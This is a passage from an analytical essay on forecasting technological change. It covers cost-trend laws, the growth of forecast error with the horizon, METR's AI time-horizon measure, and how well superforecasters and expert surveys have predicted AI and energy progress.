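This defense is consistent with the conjunction rule. Hanson can accept that his scenario is improbable and still think it worth studying, because he wants to learn what would follow if it happened. But his conclusion about attention needs stronger assumptions than it seems to. Suppose one scenario is nine times as likely as another, and researchers want to know as much as possible about whichever one happens. If their knowledge of a scenario grows with the square root of the effort they spend on it, the best division of effort is 81 to 1, which is less even than the probabilities. If it grows with the logarithm of effort, the best division is 9 to 1. Hanson is right only if returns diminish faster than that. They may diminish that fast for a scenario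 nobody has examined, but probably not for every neglected idea.

Detail can also correct a bias toward thinking about the future too abstractly. Hanson's *Abstract/Distant Future Bias* (2008) draws on psychological research suggesting that people think more abstractly about distant things than about near ones. A person who imagines "cheap clean energy" is unlikely to think about who will rewire the factories. Working through the details makes a forecaster notice such obstacles, which Paul David thought people usually miss. Detail also gives later readers specific claims to check, as they have done with AI 2027, a detailed scenario of AI development from 2025.

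Hanson had earlier raised the opposite doubt in a 2005 mailing-list message, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*. He asked whether people overestimate technical change because they take an "inside view", imagining the particular process that will produce an innovation, rather than an "outside view", which looks at how long similar innovations took in the past. For example, someone who has pictured every step toward a new engine can easily forget that most new engines take decades to spread.

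Tversky and Kahneman's position is consistent with both parts of Hanson's view. They accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help set bounds on its probability, but warn against using them as the main way to estimate it. Relying on scenarios leads people to overestimate outcomes that need a series of likely steps and underestimate those that could come about in many unlikely ways. This bias could mislead both people who forecast upheaval from a single detailed story and skeptics who find flaws in that story but forget the other ways upheaval could happen.

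### Broad in content, exact in wording

The conjunction rule is a reason to leave unnecessary details out of a forecast, and Kent's experience is a reason to define exactly what remains. The Forecasting Research Institute's question about AGI comes close to doing both. A system from any developer, using any technical method, would count, but the criteria specify how well it must perform, in which occupations and at what cost.

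Broader forecasts create more borderline cases. A battery-electric truck is easy to recognize, but a forecaster who asks about trucks "burning no fossil fuel" has to decide how to count hybrids and engines that run on a blend of diesel and biofuel. Measuring the result helps more than listing devices, so the rule for judging the forecast could count the share of freight moved without fossil fuel, whatever kind of truck carries it.

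Exact wording also adds details that a forecast can get wrong. If the threshold is half of all freight in 2050, a share of 49 percent makes the forecast false, although hardly anyone would notice the difference on the roads. A forecaster can reduce this problem by giving probabilities for several thresholds and years. A measure that captures the wrong thing is harder to fix. The economic growth test, for example, would miss an upheaval that destroyed wealth.

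The rule is sound, but it does not tell a forecaster how broad to be, which depends on who will use the forecast. The finance ministry and the equipment company need different answers, and one forecaster can serve both by stating the claims separately. The forecaster might give an 80 percent chance that trucks burning no fossil fuel will carry most freight in 2050 and, if they do, an 80 percent chance that battery-electric trucks alone will carry most of it. If hydrogen trucks carry most freight instead, the first forecast scores 0.04, while the implied 64 percent forecast for batteries scores 0.41. Readers could see from the two scores that the forecaster was right about diesel and wrong about its replacement.

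## Which trends can be extrapolated, and how far?

A forecast of the spread of battery-electric trucks will probably start with the price of batteries, which has fallen for more than thirty years. Extending a price trend like this for ten or twenty years often works well, as long as the forecaster gives a range. It works less well over a lifetime, and it doesn't predict what people will do with the cheaper product.

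### Progress with time and progress with production

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later ran the chipmaker Intel, noticed that the number of transistors on a chip was growing at a steady rate. He eventually put this at one doubling every two years. Researchers now apply "Moore's law" to any technology whose cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

*p*(*t*) = *p*(0) × exp(*μt*)

Here *p*(0) is the starting cost, *t* is the number of years and *μ* is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when costs fall. If *μ* is −0.10, the cost halves about every seven years.

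The engineer Theodore Wright had proposed a different rule in 1936, after studying the cost of airplanes. In Wright's law, cost depends on *x*, the total number of units ever made:

*c* = *B* × *x*^(−*w*)

*B* and *w* are constants for each technology. Every doubling of total production cuts the cost by the same percentage (20 percent if *w* is 0.32). *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) notes that Wright considered only the manufacture of a fixed design, where costs fell because workers gained experience and better tools. Later researchers applied his rule more widely. According to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010), the cost of Ford's Model T followed it quite well.

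The two laws have different implications for a government considering whether to subsidize solar panels. Under Wright's law, the extra production will make panels cheaper sooner, whereas under Moore's law it will make no difference, because costs fall with time regardless of how much is produced.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested both laws and four alternatives on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. They fitted each formula to the data available at a past date and compared its forecasts with what happened later, a method called hindcasting. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. One formula combining the two laws fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that the researchers dropped it from the final comparison.

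The economist Devendra Sahal explained in 1979 why the two laws might perform so similarly. If total production grows as exp(*gt*) while cost falls as exp(−*mt*), then cost is proportional to *x*^(−*m*/*g*), which is Wright's law with *w* = *m*/*g*. Nagy and colleagues found that production did grow roughly exponentially in almost every case. In a later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Wright's law again did only slightly better, and the two laws usually erred in the same direction. A forecaster can therefore use either, but the government can't tell from these data whether its subsidy will work.

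Bill Gates said that people had been "spoiled and deeply confused" by the rapid improvement of computers. Nagy and colleagues found that other technologies also improve exponentially, but more slowly. The examples below come from Farmer and Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) and cover different periods.

| Technology | Average yearly fall in cost | Time for cost to halve | Yearly noise (standard deviation of log cost changes) |
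|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 10 months | 0.83 |
| Transistors | 39% | 17 months | 0.24 |
| Solar panels | 10% | 7 years | 0.15 |
| PVC plastic | 7% | 10 years | 0.06 |
| Milk (US) | 2% | 35 years | 0.02 |

Technologies that improve faster usually have noisier trends, so a steep trend is not necessarily easier to forecast. Computing's trend was both steep and long-lasting, which is probably one reason the forecasts about computers and communication on Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list were more accurate than the others.

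### How quickly the error grows

Farmer and Lafond turned Moore's law into a random walk with drift. Let *y* be the natural logarithm of cost. Each year, *y* changes by the average trend plus a random shock:

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *μ* + *n*(*t*)

Shocks have a lasting effect in this model. If a silicon shortage makes solar panels more expensive this year, next year's change starts from the higher price. Forecasters using older methods usually drew a fixed trend line and assumed each year's deviation from it was temporary.

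A forecaster who looks *τ* years ahead, using *m* yearly changes in cost, multiplies the average past change by *τ*. If *K* is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, the variance of the forecast error is roughly

*K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The *τ* inside the brackets comes from future shocks, which accumulate even if the forecaster knows the true trend. The *τ*²/*m* comes from estimating the trend from limited data. The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the record. Beyond that point, most of the error comes from uncertainty about the trend, and the error grows almost in proportion to the horizon.

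Farmer and Lafond checked this against 6,391 hindcasts of up to 20 years. Errors grew with the horizon as predicted, but squared errors were about twice the predicted size because good and bad years tend to come in runs, so Farmer and Lafond corrected for these runs. Progress more than 11 years ahead also appeared slightly slower than the trend implied, although few technologies had records long enough to test this.

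For example, a solar panel cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013, when *μ* was −0.10, *K* was 0.15, and the record covered 33 years. The expected change in log cost by 2030, 17 years later, is 17 × −0.10 = −1.7, so the central forecast is 0.82 × exp(−1.7), or 15 cents per watt. The basic formula gives a standard deviation of 0.15 × √(17 + 17²/33) = 0.76, and the correction for runs raises it to 1.03. A range of two standard deviations either way runs from 2 cents to $1.18, a factor of about 7.9 on each side of the central forecast. The chance that panels will cost more in 2030 than in 2013 is about 5 percent.

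The same calculation gives quite different ranges for other horizons and shorter records.

| Years ahead | Years of data | Central forecast, cents per watt | Range, two standard deviations either way | Chance of costing more than in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33 | 30 | 7 to 129 | 8% |
| 17 | 33 | 15 | 2 to 118 | 5% |
| 17 | 10 | 15 | 1 to 228 | 11% |
| 47 | 33 | 0.7 | 0.01 to 59 | 2% |

The last row covers the median person's remaining 47 years. Its price range is too wide to be much use, but the forecast that panels will be cheaper than in 2013 is safer than at ten years. That confidence depends on the trend continuing for 47 years, more than twice as long as any horizon Farmer and Lafond tested. The central forecast is a price under a cent per watt, which might not cover the cost of the glass.

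Their test also favored technologies that kept improving. They started with 66 and dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant, including nuclear power, gasoline and refined sugar. They judged significance on each technology's full record, so the test could have left out a technology that improved at first and then stalled. Their error ranges are therefore probably too narrow for someone who doesn't yet know whether a new technology will keep improving.

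### Solar power and the experts

Trend extrapolation did better on solar power than most energy models did. In *Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (2022), Rupert Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast solar costs would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6 percent a year and none exceeded 6 percent, but costs fell by about 15 percent a year. Extending the earlier trend of 10 percent a year would also have underestimated the decline, but by much less. The International Energy Agency also repeatedly projected that yearly solar installations would level off, but they kept growing.

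Meng and colleagues (2021) compared experts' probability estimates and forecasts from trend models with the actual costs of six energy technologies in 2019. The trend models were closer on the whole, although both methods underestimated progress in almost every case. Farmer and Lafond's solar forecast has also underestimated progress so far. It implied 27 cents a watt for 2024, with a range starting at about 6 cents. By the end of that year, Chinese manufacturers, who had built too many factories, were selling panels for about 10 cents a watt, or 7 to 8 cents in 2013 money.

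Solar power is a famous success, so its example makes extrapolation look more reliable than it is. Experts on solar power forecast costs that were too high, whereas Farmer and Lafond report that forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Both groups of experts seem to have given the measured trend too little weight.

There is still no agreed best way to extrapolate. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) searched 5,498 articles and found only 25 studies that described their data and methods clearly and tested their forecasts on held-back data.

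### When a trend ends

Many technologies follow an S-curve, in which progress is slow at first, then rapid, and finally levels off. In the simplest version, performance *x* grows at a yearly rate of *k*(1 − *x*/*L*), where *L* is the ceiling. At 1 percent of the ceiling, growth is 99 percent as fast as it would be with no ceiling, and at 10 percent, 90 percent as fast. Ordinary noise easily hides such small differences. Forecasters can therefore learn very little from early data about where the ceiling is, and a good exponential fit is not evidence that no ceiling exists.

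A series of S-curves can keep a trend going for much longer than any single technology could. *The real cost of sequencing* describes Moore's law for chips this way, with a new innovation taking over as an older one levels off. Chip companies also planned their research around the law, so it was partly a target that the industry worked to meet. But processor clock speeds, which rose quickly through the 1990s, stalled in the mid-2000s because faster chips ran too hot. Engineers could still fit more transistors on a chip, so a forecaster who had extrapolated both trends would have been right about transistor counts but badly wrong about clock speed.

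Some trends end because customers do not want to pay for more. Airliners cruised at about 200 miles an hour in 1936 and about 600 in 1958, and they fly no faster today. If their speed had kept tripling every 22 years, they would now fly at nearly 18,000 miles an hour, fast enough to orbit the Earth. Air resistance rises sharply near the speed of sound. Engineers overcame this with Concorde, but only at fares few passengers would pay.

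In the United States, at least, the cost of nuclear electricity never had a falling trend, and it roughly doubled or tripled. Stricter safety rules and long delays raised construction costs. Utilities then ordered fewer plants, so builders had little chance to gain the experience that lowers costs under Wright's law.

Trends can also jump. AI Impacts searched history for sudden advances and found ten that each advanced some measure by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. They include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, nuclear weapons, and a superconductor discovered in 1987 that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier ones. Another 53 jumps were smaller or less certain. Because the researchers looked for dramatic cases, these counts don't measure how often an ordinary trend jumps. Farmer and Lafond found few extreme errors in their cost data, which suggests that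 jumps in cost are rarer than jumps in what a technology can do.

### Does progress as a whole accelerate?

Ray Kurzweil accepts that individual technologies level off. According to Fisher and Severini, his law of accelerating returns is about the succession of technologies, each building on those before it. He calls this a "cascade of S-curves", in which each curve is steeper than the last, so progress as a whole keeps growing exponentially. Kurzweil traces this pattern from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang to a merger of human and artificial intelligence that he expects in the mid-2040s.

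The physicist Theodore Modis, who has fitted S-curves to a wide range of data, argued in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that exponential growth in nature is always the early part of an S-curve, and that the overall pace of change should follow the same pattern. He fitted an S-curve to a list of milestones in the history of the universe and humanity, and concluded that change was fastest around the end of the twentieth century and would now slow down.

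The history of computer chips supports Kurzweil's claim that new technologies can extend a trend after old ones level off. Nagy and colleagues also cite evidence that information technology has improved faster than exponentially over long periods. But most of the technologies they studied improved at roughly constant rates, and a successor may not appear or may fail to sell, as Concorde did. Modis is probably right that growth must slow eventually, but he can't reliably date the slowdown with the S-curve formula. Both his milestones and Kurzweil's can easily include too many recent events, because people remember those better than distant ones.

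### How long a task can AI complete?

The best-known trend in AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its researchers time human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then have AI models attempt the same tasks. They fit a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time the experts need, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. A model's time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses a chosen success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. A 50 percent horizon of five hours means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a human expert five hours, however long the model itself takes.

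The 50 percent horizon was about one hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

The doubling time depends on the period chosen. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put it at seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR estimated 196 days for the full record but 131 days for models released since 2023. Epoch AI, a research group, found that several other measures of AI capability also began improving faster around the time companies released the first "reasoning" models in 2024. It warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

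Going from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours would require a little over six doublings, which would take less than two years at 3.6 months per doubling but more than three and a half years at seven months. Farmer and Lafond's formula was built for costs and assumes a constant trend, so it can't be used to choose between these rates. But it suggests caution about extending a record of about seven years much more than seven years ahead.

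Even a forecast for a single year is hard to judge. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she forecast in January that the leading model's 50 percent horizon would reach a median of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she thought her forecast looked much too low. But the 95 percent confidence interval for that model ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the test had too few tasks hard enough for it. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her original median, although the two can't be compared exactly because the test used new tasks.

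### The same measure on real work

In November 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that such charts greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. Using data published by OpenAI and Google on their staff's use of AI agents, he estimated the 80 percent horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. He had raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Estimates based on METR's benchmark were roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which is 41 and 33 times as long.

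Comparing 27 hours with 16 minutes would exaggerate the disagreement, because the two figures use different success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their horizon on real work at a 50 percent success rate would be a few hours. But the gap is still large, at 33-fold, when the success rates are the same.

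Some of that gap comes from how METR measures the time people need for a task. Naam notes that METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and that a specialist who knows the project can be up to ten times as fast. A task that counts as five hours on the benchmark might take a company's own specialist half an hour.

METR's tasks also differ from real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of ways in which its original tasks were unrealistic. A computer could score every answer, no task involved dealing with other agents, few required careful use of a limited resource, and very few punished a single mistake. METR has since added more open-ended work, and models did poorly on some of it, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff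 considered none of the tests useful.

Naam also argues that real-world progress is much slower than the charts imply, and that the gap is growing. His evidence is strongest at the 80 percent standard. Progress looks faster in OpenAI's figures at lower success rates. Its agents completed 23 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, so the horizon at that level of reliability more than doubled in seven months. Reliability on short tasks seems to be improving more slowly than the ability to complete long ones occasionally.

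Even this comparison is uncertain, because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in those choices may explain part of the improvement. METR gives every model a fixed set of tasks, which makes models easier to compare but the results less representative of ordinary work. Naam's figures better show what an employer can delegate today without close checking, while METR's better show how models have improved.

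### From a measured trend to a changed society

A technology can improve enormously before it has much effect on society. According to Farmer and Lafond, the price of solar panels fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. Yet solar power still supplied less than 1 percent of the world's electricity in 2013, because other sources remained cheaper in most places. By 2024 its share was about 7 percent. The price fell fairly steadily, but solar power's effect depended on when it became cheaper than its competitors and how quickly people could build it.

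Computers were also slow to raise productivity, as Solow noticed. A perfect extrapolation of Moore's law from 1967 would have predicted how many transistors a chip would hold, but not when offices would become more productive.

Nobody knows what time horizon AI would have to reach before employers reorganized their work, and there may be no single threshold. OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If a job includes both, the employer still needs someone who can do the harder part and notice when the agent has failed. A task that takes a person 20 hours may also be only a small part of a job that depends on trust, physical presence or legal responsibility.

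Measures of use are closer to social effects than benchmark scores are, but they can be even harder to extrapolate. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026, 62 percent more than in September. If use kept growing at that rate for another year, the median researcher would use about $780,000 worth a day. The company would run short of money or computing power long before then, so this trend will have to slow even if the agents keep improving.

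## How well do experts and skilled forecasters judge technological change?

A rising trend doesn't show when it will bend, so people have to judge that. The best forecasters predict political events well up to about a year ahead, but their record on technology is uneven. Since 2022 they have badly underestimated AI's capabilities and overestimated two green technologies. Most correctly expected AI to have little effect on output and employment so far.

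### From one year ahead to twenty-five

Much of the evidence about superforecasters comes from a tournament that the US intelligence community's research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Five teams and a control group gave probabilities for hundreds of events, such as a deadly clash in the South China Sea in 2013. Most questions covered periods of more than a month but less than a year.

*Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that the winning team in a forecasting tournament beat the control group by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second, apparently measured by Brier score. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran the team, which had thousands of volunteers, and each year they labeled the most accurate 2 percent "superforecasters". About 70 percent of superforecasters kept that status the following year, so luck explains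 little of their success. They were also more accurate when predicting events 300 days ahead than ordinary forecasters were at 100 days.

Almost nobody has tested the same skill over decades. Tetlock asked a few long-range questions in 1988 and 1997, and in 2022 he could score the 25-year answers. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) describe the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Participants estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also estimated the chance that various national borders would change. The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better.

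| Forecasts | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other participants | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: always predicting no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other participants | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: always predicting no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

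Errors grew as forecasts looked further ahead, about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Specialist knowledge helped only with nuclear weapons. For the 25-year period, specialists gave an average probability of 72 percent to the countries that declared they had a bomb and 9 percent to those that did not. The other participants gave 52 and 13 percent.

The nuclear questions are closer to technology forecasting, but they were about which countries would acquire a device that had existed since 1945, so nobody had to foresee an invention. Specialists already knew which governments wanted it and what stood in their way. The study was also small, with 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed nuclear status. Tetlock and colleagues had deliberately chosen things that change slowly, and they concede that any long-range predictability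 they found came from "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

If an event has a 20 percent chance of happening in the next five years, and the risk stays constant, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. A smaller finding was that most participants who started at 10 percent or more raised their estimates by less than this formula requires. The risk may not have been constant, so some of these estimates may not have been mistakes. But someone who thinks this way about a technological upheaval will tend to underestimate the chance of living to see it.

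Participants in 1997 also estimated the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years. Specialists averaged 11 percent and the others 18 percent. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the specialists' average Brier score on these questions would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. A forecaster who underestimates rare events will look better than others until one happens, and 25 years was too short to show whether the specialists were skilled or lucky on this question.

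### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts 172 questions about threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes how well both groups did.

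Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent, for Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible score. AI also did better than most participants expected on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all four results, superforecasters had given the actual outcome an average probability of 9.7 percent and experts 24.6 percent.

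The same people were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000.

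One possible explanation is that a single laboratory can set an AI record, whereas cheap hydrogen requires factories, cheap electricity and customers willing to sign contracts. This explanation is incomplete, because solar panels also come from factories, and energy experts were far too pessimistic about solar power. The two green technologies lacked solar power's long record of falling prices and growing sales, so forecasters had to guess when rapid growth would start.

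Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many questions suited these rules because they were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. It may have been slightly better than assuming no change, but there was no sign that it beat extending the trend.

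The superforecasters and experts disagreed sharply about the risk of catastrophe by 2100, especially from AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with incentives for participants to share their best arguments, hardly changed anyone's mind. The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term views to trust, but the correlation between participants' accuracy on the first 38 questions and their long-run beliefs was close to zero for every risk.

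This result is weaker than it sounds because the groups' accuracy scores were too close to clearly favor either side, and only a few of the questions concerned AI. The experts did better on those few. A clearer test will come in 2030, the deadline for a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent.

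### When will machines do every task?

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016 about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Researchers answered the fourth survey in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives for each survey the year by which researchers saw a 50 percent chance of HLMI.

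| Survey | 50 percent date for HLMI | Years away at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The expected date moved 19 years closer in eight years. Forecasters who use all the available evidence should not be able to predict which way they will revise their views, so their dates should move later about as often as earlier. These researchers moved theirs earlier three times in a row, which suggests they were reacting too slowly to progress. But three revisions are not many, and the surveys did not all have the same respondents.

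The sample also has gaps. In 2023, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published in six leading venues, and analyzed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in these venues. These researchers see new systems first, but also have the strongest motive to believe in them.

Changing the question's wording creates a much larger problem. When AI Impacts asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the 50 percent date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for HLMI. The median person alive today would probably live to see the HLMI date but not 2098.

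Slow adoption can't explain this gap, because both questions were about what would be feasible, whether or not employers did it. The gap is also illogical, because every occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, every occupation can be automated. If anything, full automation of occupations should be possible a little earlier, because some tasks may not belong to any occupation. Portfolio reports that the survey's authors don't know why the difference is so large, though they say the definitions and framing may contribute.

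I suspect "task" brings to mind the kind of exercise researchers use to test AI, while "occupation" brings to mind a surgeon or a plumber.

Either way, the group's answers conflict, and averaging the two dates would not fix that. Sarma and colleagues list such framing effects among the best-documented weaknesses of expert surveys.

Survey results also depend on how researchers process the answers. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked half the participants for the years by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of existing, and the other half for its chance of existing within 10, 20 and 40 years. It then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The published year is when the average curve reaches 50 percent, so it may not match a typical respondent's answer. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts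 of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgment calls.

The researchers did better on nearer and narrower questions. In 2016, 352 of them estimated when AI would reach 32 specific milestones, such as writing a high-school essay or folding laundry. About six years later, AI could write the essay but not fold the laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the forecasts with events up to then and concluded that, overall, the researchers had been "just right", neither too hopeful nor too cautious.

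### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to collect forecasts it could score over time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three rounds, with 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organizations. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

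The median expert expected AI to assist with 18 percent of US work hours in 2030, up from about 4 percent in late 2024, and to use 7 percent of the country's electricity. Driverless cars would provide 20 percent of ride-hailing trips. Most of the disagreement was between individuals within the same profession. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's summary of these rounds, reports that only 32 of 408 comparisons between types of expert showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than chance would produce. These results give little support to the common view that economists are more skeptical about AI than the people who build it.

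The panel has twice rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on Silver's Technological Richter Scale. The table shows the average probabilities from spring 2026 and how the average expected level changed among people who answered both times.

| Group | Level 8 | Level 9 | Level 10 | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 35% | 24% | 11% | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 34% | 23% | 8.5% | 7.50 | 7.89 |

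The institute gives the Industrial Revolution as an example of level 9. If we count level 9 as society-shaking, experts put the chance of such a change from AI by 2040 at about 35 percent, and superforecasters put it at about 32 percent. Both groups considered level 8, the level of electricity and cars, the most likely single outcome.

The median expert's AGI dates from the same round imply a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039 (a quarter of the 80 percent chance before 2100), well below the 35 percent chance of a level 9 or 10 impact by 2040. Part of the gap may come from comparing a median with an average, which a few very high answers can raise. Experts may also believe that AI could transform society without meeting the institute's demanding definition of AGI. If these explanations don't account for the gap, the answers are inconsistent, as they were in the AI Impacts survey.

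Superforecasters no longer seem more skeptical than experts about how soon AI will advance. They gave AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100, and their median year was 2047, compared with 2050 for experts. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about METR's time horizon, specifically when AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters and 2030 among experts.

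Even so, both groups soon appeared to have underestimated short-term progress. In a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, when the 80 percent horizon was 1.5 hours, the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

### What the 23 percent meant

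Murphy and colleagues misdescribed the most striking number in LEAP's first report. They wrote that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance that the world in 2030 would best match a "rapid progress" scenario, in which AI outperforms any software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose that scenario in 2030, so the 23 percent is a predicted share of the vote, not the probability the average expert gave to rapid progress.

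Suppose one expert is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 26 percent of the panel to vote for "rapid". A second expert gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance. She expects 90 percent of the panel to vote for it if it happens and 10 percent if it doesn't, so her average expected vote is 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10 = 26 percent. Both experts give the same answer, even though only the second thinks rapid progress is possible.

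After readers pointed this out, the institute corrected the report and the summary to say that the average expert thinks 23 percent of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. But some panelists may have misread the question and given their own probability of rapid progress, so nobody can be sure what the 23 percent measures.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) also objects that even the "slow" scenario described very capable AI, including household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher. Respondents who expected less had no suitable option, and seeing this scenario labelled slow may have led others to expect more.

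The institute had good reason to ask about votes, because "rapid progress" has no agreed measure, whereas anyone can count votes in 2030 and score the forecasts. Its AGI question also depends on a future vote, but the answers to that question are probabilities that a majority will agree. These probabilities still combine each expert's view of AI with their view of the rest of the panel.

### The Millennium Prize Problems

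In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven of the most important unsolved problems in mathematics and offered a prize for solving each. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2025, when experts surveyed by LEAP estimated the chance that AI would solve another, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The median estimate was 60 percent. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81 percent, and another quarter gave 30 percent or less.

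It took little more than a year. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that in November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

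The median expert was right that AI would probably do this, but expected it to take far longer than it did. The panel did fairly well by the Brier score, where lower is better. A forecast of 60 percent scores 0.16 when the event happens, while 30 percent scores 0.49 and 81 percent scores 0.04. But the score doesn't reflect how early the event came. If the chance had been constant over time, a 60 percent chance by the end of 2040 would imply only about a 7 percent chance in the first 15 months. Most experts probably expected AI to improve over the period, which would make an early solution even less likely.

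The researchers in the AI Impacts survey were further off. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that in December 2024 their median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was about 2054, 12 years after the survey's date for machines that do every task better than people (HLMI). The two dates are logically consistent, because people had not solved these problems either, but few of the researchers can have expected AI to solve them before HLMI.

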